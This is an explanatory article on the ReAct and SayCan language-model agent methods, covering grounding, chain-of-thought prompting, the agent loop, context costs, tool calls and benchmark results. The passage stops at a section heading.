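# ReAct and SayCan: language-model agents that reason as they act and robots that plan within their abilities

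## What did language models lack as planners in 2022?

ReAct and SayCan are two methods for turning a large language model into an agent, a system in which the model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. Researchers at Google published both in 2022, ReAct jointly with Princeton University. SayCan controls a one-armed mobile robot in an office kitchen. ReAct works entirely in text. It looks things up in Wikipedia, plays a household text game and shops on a simulated website. In their main experiments, both methods use a language model without further training and add something around it to supply what training on text had left out.

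In 2022, language models could respond to a request for help with answers that a robot could not act on. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced SayCan, describes a user who has spilled a drink and asks a kitchen robot for help. According to *Towards Helpful Robots* (Ichter and Hausman, 2022), Google's blog post on the system, OpenAI's model GPT-3 suggested trying a vacuum cleaner. The robot could pick up a sponge and drive to a table, but it could not vacuum. Google's FLAN, a model tuned to follow instructions, apologised for the spill.

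*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) provides the other example. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, was asked to check the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010, reasoning step by step with nothing to consult. The model wrote that the film was American, then that it dated from 2010, and concluded that the claim was true. The film dates from 2007. The conclusion followed logically from the earlier steps, but the model had invented the date.

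The vacuum cleaner is decent advice for a person who owns one but not for this robot in this kitchen, while the date is wrong for everybody. Researchers call the remedy for both mistakes grounding, which means tying the model's output to facts about the world it acts in. SayCan used facts about what the robot can do now, and ReAct used facts that an action can return as text.

### Generating and scoring

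A language model assigns probabilities to text. For a text $W$ made up of pieces $w_0, w_1, \dots, w_n$, it computes

$$p(W) = \prod_{j=0}^{n} p(w_j \mid w_{<j}),$$

the probability of each piece given all the pieces before it, multiplied together. This allows two quite different uses. A program can generate: take a likely next piece, append it, and repeat until a whole answer stands there. Or it can score: take a phrase that somebody has already written and compute how probable it is as a continuation. Suppose the text so far asks how the robot would bring a coke can and then begins the reply with "I would: 1." A scoring system computes the probability of "find a coke can", of "pick up the apple" and of every other phrase on a fixed list, then ranks them.

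ReAct has the model generate actions as text, while SayCan has it score a fixed list of actions, and the kind of action largely determines which method makes sense. A search query can be any string, so no list could include every option. A robot can carry out only the movements it was trained on, so its options can be listed. Ichter and Hausman count the restriction to preset responses as a safety benefit. It stops the model from suggesting a vacuum cleaner when the robot has no skill for using one, but still lets it suggest picking up an apple in a room without apples. The restriction also makes the result depend on how each action is worded. Ahn and colleagues warn that a misspelling, or "a" in place of "an", can distort a phrase's score.

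Scoring by itself does not produce better plans either. On 101 kitchen instructions, choosing the phrase with the highest language score gave a correct plan 67% of the time, while letting the model write freely and then matching each step to the nearest available movement gave 74%. The difference is about seven instructions, so it is weak evidence that free writing works better. Scoring is useful mainly because it gives every option a number, which SayCan can multiply by an estimate of whether the movement would succeed. Adding that estimate raised planning success to 84%.

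### Exemplars and chains of thought

Both designs steer the model through its prompt, the text that precedes the task, and particularly through exemplars, which are worked examples for the model to imitate. Exemplars convey format at least as much as knowledge. Ahn and colleagues varied the number of exemplars in a text-only simulator with 50 instructions. With none, the model got the steps right about half the time but rarely signalled that a plan was finished, so only 10% of plans passed when they also had to end with "done". One exemplar raised that figure to 64%, and the full prompt, with seventeen, raised it to 88%.

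Chain-of-thought prompting, described in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022), adds the working between question and answer to the exemplars. In one exemplar, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The exemplar works out that two cans of three make six and that 5 + 6 = 11, then gives the answer. The next problem is about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After exemplars with only answers, the model produced 27. After exemplars with working, it wrote 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and got the right answer.

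Eight examples of this kind were enough for PaLM to set a record on GSM8K, a standard collection of math word problems. The gains appeared only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than without them.

Wei and colleagues also ran controls. Accuracy stayed near the level of ordinary prompting when the model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, and also when it wrote the reasoning after the answer. So neither extra computation nor activating the model's stored knowledge is enough to explain the gain. The steps have to come before the answer, where they can influence it. This is also why a false date in the steps can determine the verdict. The apple problem includes every fact the model needs, but the film claim lacks the deciding fact, and chain-of-thought prompting has no way to look it up.

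### The agent cycle

An agent does have such a means. At step $t$ it receives an observation $o_t$, the text or other data that the environment returns, and takes an action $a_t$, an output that does something outside the model. Before each action the model reads its context,

$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \dots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

along with the instructions and exemplars. A program around the model, the scaffold, assembles this context, carries out the action and appends the next observation. The record of one whole attempt is a trajectory.

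In the film example, an agent with a search action looked up the title and received the opening of the Wikipedia article. It then had the year 2007 in its context when it judged the claim, which it rejected. ReAct adds thoughts to this cycle. A thought is text that the agent writes for itself between actions, and it changes only the context.

Wei and colleagues had already prompted language models to reason before planning a robot's actions. In one of their worked examples, a user asks for something that isn't a fruit, and the answer briefly explains the choice of an energy bar before listing the robot's movements. But the reasoning happens only once, before the whole plan, so it can't be revised in light of the results.

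Language models had also already acted in a cycle. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser with commands to search, follow a link, scroll and quote a passage. After each command, the model received a new summary of the question, the current page and its progress, then issued the next command. 56% of the time, human judges preferred the best version's answers to those written by people using the same browser.

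WebGPT's drawback was the training it needed. Nakano and colleagues held that a model trained on ordinary text could not use the browser because it would not know the format of the commands. They therefore trained the model on about 6,000 demonstrations of people browsing and about 21,500 human comparisons between answers. Ten months later, ReAct put a simpler set of three Wikipedia commands into a prompt, with six examples for one set of questions and three for another. WebGPT also did not have the model write out its reasoning before choosing a command.

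### Plans that read well and do not run

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested how well a model could plan without training for the task. The researchers gave GPT-3 one example and the name of a household task, and had it write the steps. To measure correctness, they had ten people read each plan and decide whether it would complete the task. To count as executable, a plan had to run in VirtualHome, a simulated household. The simulator had to recognise every step, and no step could break a common-sense condition, for example by taking milk from a closed fridge.

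Across 88 tasks, the readers judged GPT-3's plans correct 77.9% of the time, compared with 70.1% for plans that people had written. But only 7.8% of GPT-3's plans would run.

The comparison with people favors GPT-3, because the human planners had to use the simulator's fixed vocabulary while GPT-3 could write anything. The 7.8% executability is the figure that matters for an agent, which has to carry out the plan. "Microwave the chocolate milk" is clear to any reader, but it doesn't match any single action and object in VirtualHome. High executability alone doesn't make a plan useful, though. Smaller models scored higher on it, mostly by copying the example they were given and ignoring the task.

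Huang and colleagues dealt with this by translating each generated step into one the simulator allowed. A second language model converted the generated step and all 47,522 allowed steps into vectors of numbers. The program picked an allowed step, mainly by closeness of meaning, and added it to the prompt before GPT-3 wrote the next one, so that later steps followed from allowed ones. The program also chose an exemplar that resembled the task.

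Executability rose to 73.1%, while correctness fell to 66.1%. Correctness fell partly because the translation found no good match for phrases that combined several actions, such as brushing teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste.

Even then, the plan is for a generic house, because the prompt includes no observations. The method cannot stack two plates to the right of a cup, since it assumes there is only one object of each kind. Engineers call this design an open loop because the planner never receives the results of earlier actions. In a closed loop, such as WebGPT's, the planner receives those results before choosing its next action.

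### Skills and affordances

SayCan avoids translation by starting from the robot's skills, short behaviours that each carry a text label such as "pick up the sponge". The system scores only these labels, so the robot has some training or programming for every step it selects. A skill on the list may still not work at a given moment. For example, "pick up the apple" is on the list even when there is no apple on the counter.

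Ahn and colleagues borrowed a concept for this from psychology. James J. Gibson, the American psychologist who coined the noun "affordance", uses it in *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of a 1979 book, to mean what an environment offers an animal, good or bad. An affordance depends on both the environment and the animal. A firm, flat surface at knee height affords sitting, but knee height is lower for a child than for an adult. A hand can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one. Similarly, the vacuum cleaner affords cleaning to a person but not to a robot that cannot operate it.

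Gibson treats an affordance as a real feature of the situation, which an animal may perceive or misperceive. SayCan instead uses an affordance score, an estimate of the probability that the robot would complete a given skill from its present state. For picking up objects, the estimate comes from a value function, a learned function that predicts future reward. Suppose the reward is 1 if the skill succeeds and 0 if it fails, with no discount for delay. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is $1 \cdot p + 0 \cdot (1-p) = p$, so a function that predicts the reward well also predicts the chance of success.

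Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that SayCan does not easily react when a skill fails despite a high score. The value functions receive new camera images before every choice, but the language model's prompt contains only the instruction and the skills chosen so far, not their outcomes.

### The order of events

WebGPT appeared in December 2021, the papers on chain-of-thought prompting and zero-shot planners in January 2022, and SayCan in April. Ahn and colleagues describe the zero-shot planners paper as concurrent work, so "predecessor" is a little too strong, though the SayCan baseline that scored 74% used a roughly equivalent method.

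SayCan first ran on FLAN. In July, *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) fed reports of success and failure back to a robot's planner as text. By 16 August, when Ichter and Hausman published their post, SayCan's main model was PaLM, and the 84% figure comes from that later version.

ReAct came in October, with its main results on PaLM as well. Yao and colleagues credit *Inner Monologue* as the first closed-loop system of its kind. That is true of robot planners, but WebGPT's model already read each page before issuing its next command. They claim a different contribution for ReAct. Yao and Cao (2022) write in *ReAct*, Google's blog post on the method, that models that reasoned had no contact with the outside world, while models that acted did not reason about their goals or keep a working memory over a long task.

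| | ReAct | SayCan |
|---|---|---|
| What it adds | Written thoughts between actions | An estimate, for each skill, of whether it would succeed now |
| Where its information about the world comes from | Text that the environment returns after each action | Camera images, through learned value functions, and object locations known in advance |
| What it leaves unchecked | Whether a thought is true, and whether an action is feasible or wise before the agent takes it | Whether the last skill worked, and whether the language model's rating was right |

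## How does ReAct combine reasoning with action?

ReAct treats a thought as one more move that the agent can make. The agent picks each action $a_t$ from a set $A$, following a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$, which gives every possible action a probability in the context $c_t$. Yao and colleagues enlarge the set:

$$\hat{A} = A \cup L$$

Here $L$ is the space of all language, so it contains every text the model could write. An action from $A$ still brings back an observation. A text $\hat{a}_t$ from $L$ does not, and the context just grows by that text:

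$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

The model can use a thought to split a goal into steps, pick out the useful line from a long observation, recall a common-sense fact, track progress, or change the plan after a failed search. Yao and colleagues argue that agents need thoughts because the context often implies the right action without stating it. In one of their examples, an agent without thoughts took three actions, read three results and then gave a wrong answer. To answer correctly, it would have had to combine the question and all three results in a single step.

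Because $L$ has no limit, an agent learning from scratch would have to find the few useful sentences among all the possible ones. ReAct therefore depends on a model that has already learned, from a large amount of text, which sentences make sense in which contexts.

### Why a thought can improve the next action

Shunyu Yao, ReAct's first author, returned to this puzzle in his essay *The Second Half* (Yao, 2025), where he calls reasoning "a strange kind of action". In his example, one of two boxes holds a million dollars and the other is empty, so a random pick is worth $500,000 on average. If infinitely many empty boxes are added, a random pick is worth nothing. Thoughts are like the empty boxes because no thought earns a reward by itself, so adding them to an agent's options ought to make it perform badly.

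Yao answers that the agent does not pick at random, because training on language has already exposed it to countless situations in which people thought something and then chose well. Without thoughts, that training carried over poorly. Yao's earlier agent CALM, which used a pre-trained language model to play text games, needed millions of steps of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to improve at a single game, and the skill did not transfer to new ones. In *The Second Half*, Yao apologises for not fully making sense of why reasoning helps, and the box story is closer to an intuition than to an argument.

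Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, give a more exact answer. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that moves between states and collects rewards, and add a second state, $\tau$, for what the agent is currently thinking. For a language model, $\tau$ is the reasoning text written so far. An ordinary action changes only the state of the world, $s$, while a thought changes only $\tau$ and earns no reward. The agent's next move depends on both $s$ and $\tau$.

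In this model a perfect agent never thinks. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a future reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1. An agent that thinks $k$ times before acting therefore gets only $\gamma^k$ of what the same action would have brought at once. Thinking can pay only for an agent whose immediate choices are imperfect. Write $v(s,\tau)$ for the reward the agent can expect from thought state $\tau$, and $\tau'$ for the thought state after one more thought. If the agent would otherwise act at once, training will switch it to thinking only when

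$$\gamma \, v(s,\tau') > v(s,\tau).$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the best immediate action has a value of 0.5. If a thought would raise the value to 0.6, the agent should think first, because the discounted value is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. If the thought would raise it only to 0.55, the agent should act immediately, because 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495.

This result concerns training, but the main form of ReAct involves none. The inequality still applies to prompted thoughts, which help only if the model already acts better with them in its context than without them. On this account, a thought brings out better behaviour that the model is capable of but would not otherwise have shown.

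Hanna and Corrado tested the idea in a small world without language. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid could move or output a letter that had no effect on the grid. They first trained it to imitate a player who headed for the lower right corner after the letter A and for the upper left corner after B. Then they rewarded it for visiting the two corners in that order, a task it had never seen. The agent learned to output A, walk to the first corner, output B and walk to the second. It learned much faster than a copy that could not use the letters, and agents without the earlier training did not learn at all. The researchers were surprised that the copy without letters made some progress. It did so because moving down two or three times in a row partly served the same function as the letter A.

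They also gave 11 language models sums of five four-digit numbers. No model got more than 7.2% right when it had to answer immediately. When the researchers wrote the running totals into the prompt, accuracy rose to between 28.5% and 96.1%. But these totals were correct and left only two numbers to add. The test therefore shows that models can use a good thought, but not how often they write one. A bad thought can affect the answer just as much, as the false film date did.

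The model also assumes that the environment doesn't change while the agent thinks. This is true of a Wikipedia page or a text game, but when an agent drives a car, the traffic keeps moving while it thinks.

### One question, step by step

Yao and colleagues tried ReAct on two collections of factual tasks. HotpotQA contains questions that need at least two Wikipedia passages, and FEVER contains claims to label as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The agent starts with the bare question or claim and has three actions:

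- `search[entity]` returns the first five sentences of the Wikipedia page with that title, or five similar titles if there is no such page.
- `lookup[string]` returns the next sentence on the page that contains the string, like the find command in a browser.
- `finish[answer]` ends the task with that answer.

These tools were much weaker than the retrieval systems of the time. The researchers kept them weak to imitate a person using Wikipedia and to make the model find the right page by reasoning.

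The program around the model is short. The code that Yao (2023) released as *ReAct Prompting* runs GPT-3 on HotpotQA, and without its logging and error handling it comes to this:

```
context = instructions + 6 exemplars + question
for i = 1 to 7:
    text = model(context + "Thought i:"), cut off before "Observation i:"
    thought, action = split text at "Action i:"
    observation = run(action)
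    context = context + thought + action + observation
    if action is finish: return its answer
return an empty answer
```

The cut-off after each action is essential because a language model continues text, and in this format an observation naturally follows an action. Without the cut-off, the model would write the search result itself and go back to making up facts.

The split fails when the model doesn't write an action in the expected place. Yao's program then keeps the first line as the thought and calls the model again for the action alone.

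One of the six HotpotQA exemplars asks whom Matt Groening named the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after, following a distracting remark about a song by the musician Allie Goertz. Here is the whole trajectory, slightly shortened.

| Step | Thought | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The question comes down to where Milhouse's name is from, so only Milhouse needs a search. | `search[Milhouse]` | Milhouse Mussolini Van Houten is a recurring *Simpsons* character, created by Matt Groening. |
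| 2 | The paragraph does not explain the name. Looking up "named after" might help. | `lookup[named after]` | Result 1 of 1: the name comes from US president Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. |
| 3 | The name comes from Nixon, so the answer is Richard Nixon. | `finish[Richard Nixon]` | None. The task ends. |

The first thought leaves out Goertz, who is irrelevant to the answer. The second states what is missing and turns it into a query. Another exemplar shows how to handle an ambiguous title. A search for "High Plains" returns a note that two regions share the name, and the next thought specifies the one in the United States.

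A person wrote these exemplars, thoughts included. On a test question, the model writes the thoughts and actions, and Wikipedia supplies the observations.

### Dense and sparse thoughts

In the question tasks, the model writes a thought before every action. Yao and colleagues call such thoughts dense. The program enforces this pattern by ending each prompt with the word "Thought" and a number, and the model then produces the thought and the action in one call.

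Writing a thought before every action would be wasteful in a game that takes dozens of moves. For ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, and for the shopping site WebShop, the examples in the prompt contain only occasional thoughts, and the model chooses when to write its own. In ALFWorld, the model writes one line at a time, and Yao's program treats any line that begins with "think:" as a thought. The program sends the thought to the game like any other command but replaces the game's response with "OK," so in practice the thought does get an observation, but one with no information in it.

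In one ALFWorld exemplar, the task is to put an apple on a side table. The first thought lists where apples usually are, starting with the fridge. The agent then takes ten actions without another thought, searching the fridge, three dining tables and several other places before it finds an apple in the garbage can. In a second thought, it notes that it has found the apple and that the side table is next. It finishes the task in two more actions. The thoughts appear only where the plan starts and where it moves to its next stage.

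Each sparse thought also uses one of the 49 turns that the GPT-3 code allows per game, so the agent can run out of turns while thinking. This limit is a practical counterpart to the discount factor in Hanna and Corrado's model.

To make the exemplars, the researchers picked training cases at random and solved them by hand, writing down their thoughts as well as their actions. They say they did not tune the format. They used six exemplars for HotpotQA and three for FEVER, and adding more did not improve the results. For WebShop, they used one.

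ALFWorld has six types of task, and the researchers wrote out three example games for each type. For each task, the program puts two of the three games for that type into the prompt, so an agent that has to heat something first reads two complete games in which someone heats something. Two examples are very little training, but they closely match the task.

### Stopping and voting

The loop needs a step limit because an agent that is making no progress may never call `finish`. Yao and colleagues allowed seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER, and found that more steps did not help. Of the runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% used all seven steps on HotpotQA and 1.33% used all five on FEVER.

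A run that reaches the limit still needs an answer from somewhere. The researchers took it from self-consistency, a method in which the model writes many separate chains of thought, with some randomness, and the program adopts the most common answer. They used 21 chains, which draw only on what the model remembers. Two rules connect the methods:

- ReAct first: if the agent returns no answer within the limit, take the majority answer from the chains.
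- Vote first: if the most common answer gets fewer than $n/2$ of the $n$ votes, run ReAct. With 21 chains, ten votes or fewer trigger the switch.

The first rule treats a missing answer as a sign that looking things up has failed, and the second treats disagreement among the chains as a sign that the model does not know. The combinations scored higher than either method alone, but neither rule catches a confident mistake. If the agent finishes with a wrong answer at step three, the system never takes a vote. If 15 of the 21 chains wrongly dated *Reign Over Me* to 2010, the vote-first system would accept that date without checking Wikipedia.

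### The cost of rereading

A language model keeps no record of its own between calls, so the program sends the entire context again at every step. Suppose the instructions, exemplars and question take up $P$ tokens, a token being a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, and each step adds $s$ more. At step $i$ the model reads $P + (i-1)s$ tokens. Over $n$ steps the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl(P + (i-1)s\bigr) = nP + s\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}.$$

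If, for illustration, $P$ = 1,500 and $s$ = 100, a seven-step run processes 12,600 tokens, of which 10,500 come from reading the same opening text seven times. A run of 100 steps processes 645,000 tokens, and a run of 200 steps processes 2.29 million. The exemplars account for most of the tokens in short runs, but the record of earlier steps accounts for most in long runs because the number of tokens read from it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps.

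Length also affects quality. *ReWOO* (2023), which proposes that agents plan all their steps in advance, found that ReAct's prompt became extremely long after more than four steps and that the model sometimes drifted away from the original question. It attributed 18 of ReAct's failures, and none of its own method's, to the 4,096-token limit of GPT-3.5, the model it used. Current models can read far more, but the record still fills with old material. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) points out that by the later steps the model is mostly rereading work that is done or has failed.

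Agents in use today still resend the record. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's software-writing agent Codex limits the computation this requires. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so the server can reuse its earlier computation and process only what is new. In the example above, 200 steps would need fresh processing for 21,400 tokens instead of 2.29 million, if every request could reuse the one before. The match has to be exact from the first token, and an early version of Codex lost the saving because it listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order.

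Reusing computation does not shorten the record, and every model has a limit on how much it can read. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user. When the record passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, and the agent then chooses its next action from that version instead of from what it originally read. ReAct, with seven steps, did not need to condense its record.

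### From parsed text to tool calls

Apart from its length, the Codex loop is recognisably the ReAct loop from 2022. The program sends the model a prompt, and the model returns either a tool call or its final reply. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and calls the model again. Afoud and Wu describe most deployed agent frameworks as this loop with a list of tools attached.

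ReAct's program had to find where the thought ended and the action began in free text, while Codex receives the action as a separate, structured record of the tool's name and arguments. In Bolin's example, the model calls a tool named "shell" with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and specifies the folder to run it in. The model can still make a poor call, for instance by naming a file that does not exist.

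Codex also starts its prompt with a list of tool definitions instead of six worked trajectories. Each definition contains the tool's name, a short description and the arguments it accepts. It includes no example of the tool being used well, so the model has to learn that in training.

In a sense this returns to WebGPT's approach, which also relied on training to teach the model its commands, but a developer can now add a new tool by describing it. For example, Bolin's list includes a tool that fetches weather alerts for a US state, and a user could have connected it that morning.

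Thoughts have survived too, in a less readable form. When the Codex model reasons before a tool call, the program stores the reasoning, the call and its output, and sends all three back at the next step in the same order as ReAct's thought, action and observation. But the stored reasoning consists of a short summary and an encrypted part that only OpenAI's servers can decode. A Codex user can therefore read only the summary, whereas anybody can read all the text that a ReAct model will reread.

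### Reasoning learned by reward

Yao and colleagues had already tried to do without exemplars. They collected 3,000 ReAct trajectories that ended in correct answers and trained smaller versions of PaLM to write similar ones. The smaller models were still imitating, however, and the trajectories they imitated were themselves modeled on a few thoughts written by researchers.

Reinforcement learning removes that dependence. Hanna and Corrado describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. The model writes its reasoning between two markers and then gives an answer. It receives a reward of 1 if a program finds the answer correct, plus a small reward for using the markers properly. The content of the reasoning is not rewarded directly, so training strengthens a line of thought only because it tends to come before correct answers. In terms of Hanna and Corrado's model,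 R1 learned which thoughts raise $v(s,\tau)$.

*The Second Half* presents this as the completion of ReAct's idea. Yao credits three ingredients: training on language, an environment in which reasoning counts as an action, and reinforcement learning on top. He says they produced R1 and OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models, along with OpenAI's agents for online research and operating a computer. Yao is not a neutral judge of how much ReAct contributed, but his account fits Hanna and Corrado's grid, where the agent learned nothing from reward alone but learned quickly from it once earlier training had given the letters a meaning.

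### The "think" tool

For part of 2025, trained reasoning had a gap where ReAct puts its thoughts. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length before it requested a tool. According to Anthropic's example code, after the tool returned a result, the model could not reason again until the user's next message.

Anthropic's *The "think" tool* (2025), published in March, offered a way around this. Developers could add a tool called "think" to the model's list. The tool takes a thought as text and, according to its description, will not obtain new information or change any data, but "just append the thought to the log". Willison (2025), who reproduces the definition in *The "think" tool*, remarks that the tool does nothing at all. It lets the model produce a thought from ReAct's set $L$ as a tool call.

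Anthropic measured the effect using τ-bench, a test in which a model handles requests from simulated customers, follows a company's policy and changes records in a database. The figures are the share of tasks completed.

| Setting | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, with added reasoning examples in the prompt | 0.370 | 0.570 |
| Retail, tool alone | 0.783 | 0.812 |

The airline gain is large, but the tool produced only part of it. The better run had both the tool and a prompt with examples of how to reason about customers' requests, while the baseline had neither. With the tool alone, the score rose above the baseline's 0.370 but stayed well below the 0.570 reached with both. Anthropic did not test the prompt without the tool. In the retail comparison, only the tool changed, and the score rose by 2.9 percentage points.

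A test on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, also measured the tool's effect on its own. The average gain was 1.6% across 30 runs with the tool and 144 without it, which is small but too consistent to be chance. Anthropic expects no benefit when a task needs only one tool call or has few rules to follow.

Models no longer need full example trajectories to learn the format of a thought or an action, but written examples can still help. On the airline task, which has a complicated policy, examples of what to think about helped a model that could also use trained reasoning.

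The "think" tool soon became mostly unnecessary. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes interleaved thinking, in which Claude reasons about each tool result before deciding what to do next. Earlier Claude 4 models need a setting dated 14 May 2025 to switch it on. In December 2025, Anthropic added a note to the "think" tool's page recommending built-in thinking in most cases. Docker's documentation for its own version, *Think Tool*, likewise recommends the tool only for models without built-in reasoning.

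Newer Claude models think between tool calls without any special setting. According to Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows*, when a developer's program sends back a tool result, it has to include the thinking that came with the call, so the thought stays in the context for the next step. Claude also chooses when to think. Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that one conversation can contain turns with and without thinking, and that developers can make thinking more or less frequent with an effort setting. This resembles ReAct's sparse thoughts, except that in ALFWorld the model had only two hand-written games as examples of where to put a thought.

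## How well did ReAct do on questions, text games and shopping?

Yao and colleagues tested ReAct on four benchmarks: two sets of factual tasks, a household text game and a simulated online shop. Most runs used PaLM-540B. In their abstract, they highlight gains of 34 percentage points in the game and 10 in the shop over agents trained on far more examples. The shopping result is solid, but the game result depends heavily on which agent ReAct is compared with. On one of the two factual tasks, ReAct alone did no better than a model answering from memory.

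To find out what each part of the method contributed, the researchers deleted pieces of their hand-written exemplars. Removing the thoughts left examples of an agent that only acts, while removing the actions and observations left a chain of thought. Removing all three left only questions and answers, which is standard prompting. Every version therefore used the same solved tasks.

### Questions and claims

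A typical HotpotQA question asks which of two magazines started first, so answering it requires an article on each. Answers are scored by exact match, meaning they count only if they match the reference answer. The FEVER score is how often the model chose the right one of the three labels.

| Method (PaLM-540B) | HotpotQA, exact match (%) | FEVER, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | 28.7 | 57.1 |
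| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting alone | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| ReAct first, then the vote | 35.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote first, then ReAct | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| Best supervised system, as listed by Yao and colleagues | 67.5 | 89.5 |

On HotpotQA, access to Wikipedia did not help PaLM on average. ReAct scored slightly below standard prompting, in which the model simply answers. But the gaps between the methods used on their own are too small to rank them. In the appendix, Yao and colleagues report a score of 29.4 for ReAct on a sample of 500 questions, the same as the chain-of-thought score in the main table.

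Looking things up helped more on FEVER, where ReAct beat chain of thought by 4.6 points. True and false claims may differ only in a small detail, such as the year of a film, and a model's memory is least reliable for such details.

Most of the combined methods' lead on HotpotQA came from voting. Voting alone scored 33.4, and adding ReAct raised that by 1.7 points. On FEVER, adding ReAct to voting raised the score by 4.2 points. With three to five chains, the combined methods matched what voting alone achieved with 21.

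The supervised scores make ReAct look further behind on FEVER than it was. The 89.5 comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which trained a model to answer from retrieved Wikipedia passages. That score is for an easier version of FEVER with only two labels, supported and refuted. With three labels, the same system scored 72.5 and the best system listed in the paper scored 76.8. This reduces the gap between ReAct's best combination and the top score from 25 points to about 12.

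The same table of results includes a less flattering comparison with BART, a model with about 400 million parameters that Lewis and colleagues trained to label claims without retrieving anything. BART scored 64.0 on three labels, practically the same as the 64.6 that PaLM reached with ReAct and 21 chains of thought. A small model can evidently learn a good deal about which label a claim will have without checking the facts. This is possible because accuracy depends only on the label. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes a stricter FEVER score that also requires a complete set of evidence for each supported or refuted claim, but Yao and colleagues reported only label accuracy.

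### Two hundred trajectories read by hand

ReAct and chain of thought got similar scores on HotpotQA in very different ways. Yao and colleagues read 200 trajectories, about 50 correct and 50 incorrect from each method.

Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. Reasoning errors, which include getting stuck repeating the same step, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures but only 16% of chain of thought's. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful. The remaining failures, 29% for ReAct and 28% for chain of thought, were right answers that did not match the reference wording.

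Among the correct answers, 6% of ReAct's and 14% of chain of thought's rested on something invented. Multiplying all these shares by the overall scores gives a rough picture of what happened across the whole benchmark:

| What happened (estimated % of all questions) | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with sound reasoning | 26 | 25 |
| Correct, but with invented facts or reasoning | 2 | 4 |
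| Right in substance, scored as wrong | 21 | 20 |
| Wrong through a reasoning error | 34 | 11 |
| Wrong after a useless search | 17 | – |
| Wrong through invented facts or reasoning | 0 | 40 |

By this estimate, both methods answered almost half the questions correctly, but exact-match scoring missed many of those answers. Hallucination affected about 44% of chain-of-thought attempts and 2% of ReAct's. The samples are small, so the gap between 6% and 14% amounts to only about four trajectories, but the gap between 0% and 56% is far too large to be due to chance.

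ReAct made about as many mistakes as chain of thought, but more of them were easy to notice, which makes them less bad for a user. The user can see from an agent's record that it searched in vain or kept repeating the same steps, whereas a fluent paragraph with an invented date looks like a good answer.

The finding of zero failures from hallucination applies only to this sample of Wikipedia questions. In the household game, Yao and colleagues show a ReAct run that failed because the model hallucinated a thought. The categories are also hard to separate, because a thought that misreads a page could count as either bad reasoning or hallucination.

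In some cases the benchmark's answer was wrong. One HotpotQA question asks about the size of a hotel that had grown since the answer was recorded. ReAct found the current figure but was marked wrong. The acting-only agent had the same access to Wikipedia but did not find the current figure.

### Smaller models and a different model

With the smaller versions of PaLM, which have 8 and 62 billion parameters, ReAct prompting came last of the four basic methods on HotpotQA, because the models struggled to learn both reasoning and acting from six examples.

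Training on 3,000 successful trajectories reversed the order, making ReAct the best of the four methods at both sizes. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on ReAct trajectories beat every prompting method on the 62-billion model, and the 62-billion model trained the same way beat every prompting method on the full PaLM. The other methods went through the same kind of training on their own successful outputs, but standard prompting and chain of thought gained much less and began to get worse after fewer training steps.

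Yao and colleagues' explanation is that training on searches teaches a model how to find facts, which is useful for every question, while training on answers or chains of thought teaches it facts, some of them invented, that rarely help with the next question. This is the strongest evidence for ReAct among the HotpotQA results, and developers later built agents in a similar way.

The researchers also ran ReAct on GPT-3 to see whether the method depended on PaLM. In their appendix, they report results only for HotpotQA and ALFWorld, the household game, and state that GPT-3 consistently did better than PaLM. Yao's published code repository lists results for all four benchmarks, and these are mixed.

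| Model with ReAct | HotpotQA (%) | FEVER (%) | ALFWorld (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-540B | 29.4 | 62.2 | 70.9 | 40 |
| GPT-3 | 30.4 | 54 | 78.4 | 35.8 |

Only the FEVER gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, and PaLM scored higher there. The ALFWorld gap is ten games out of 134. So ReAct also worked with another company's model, but the figures do not show that GPT-3 was better at using it.

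### A household made of text

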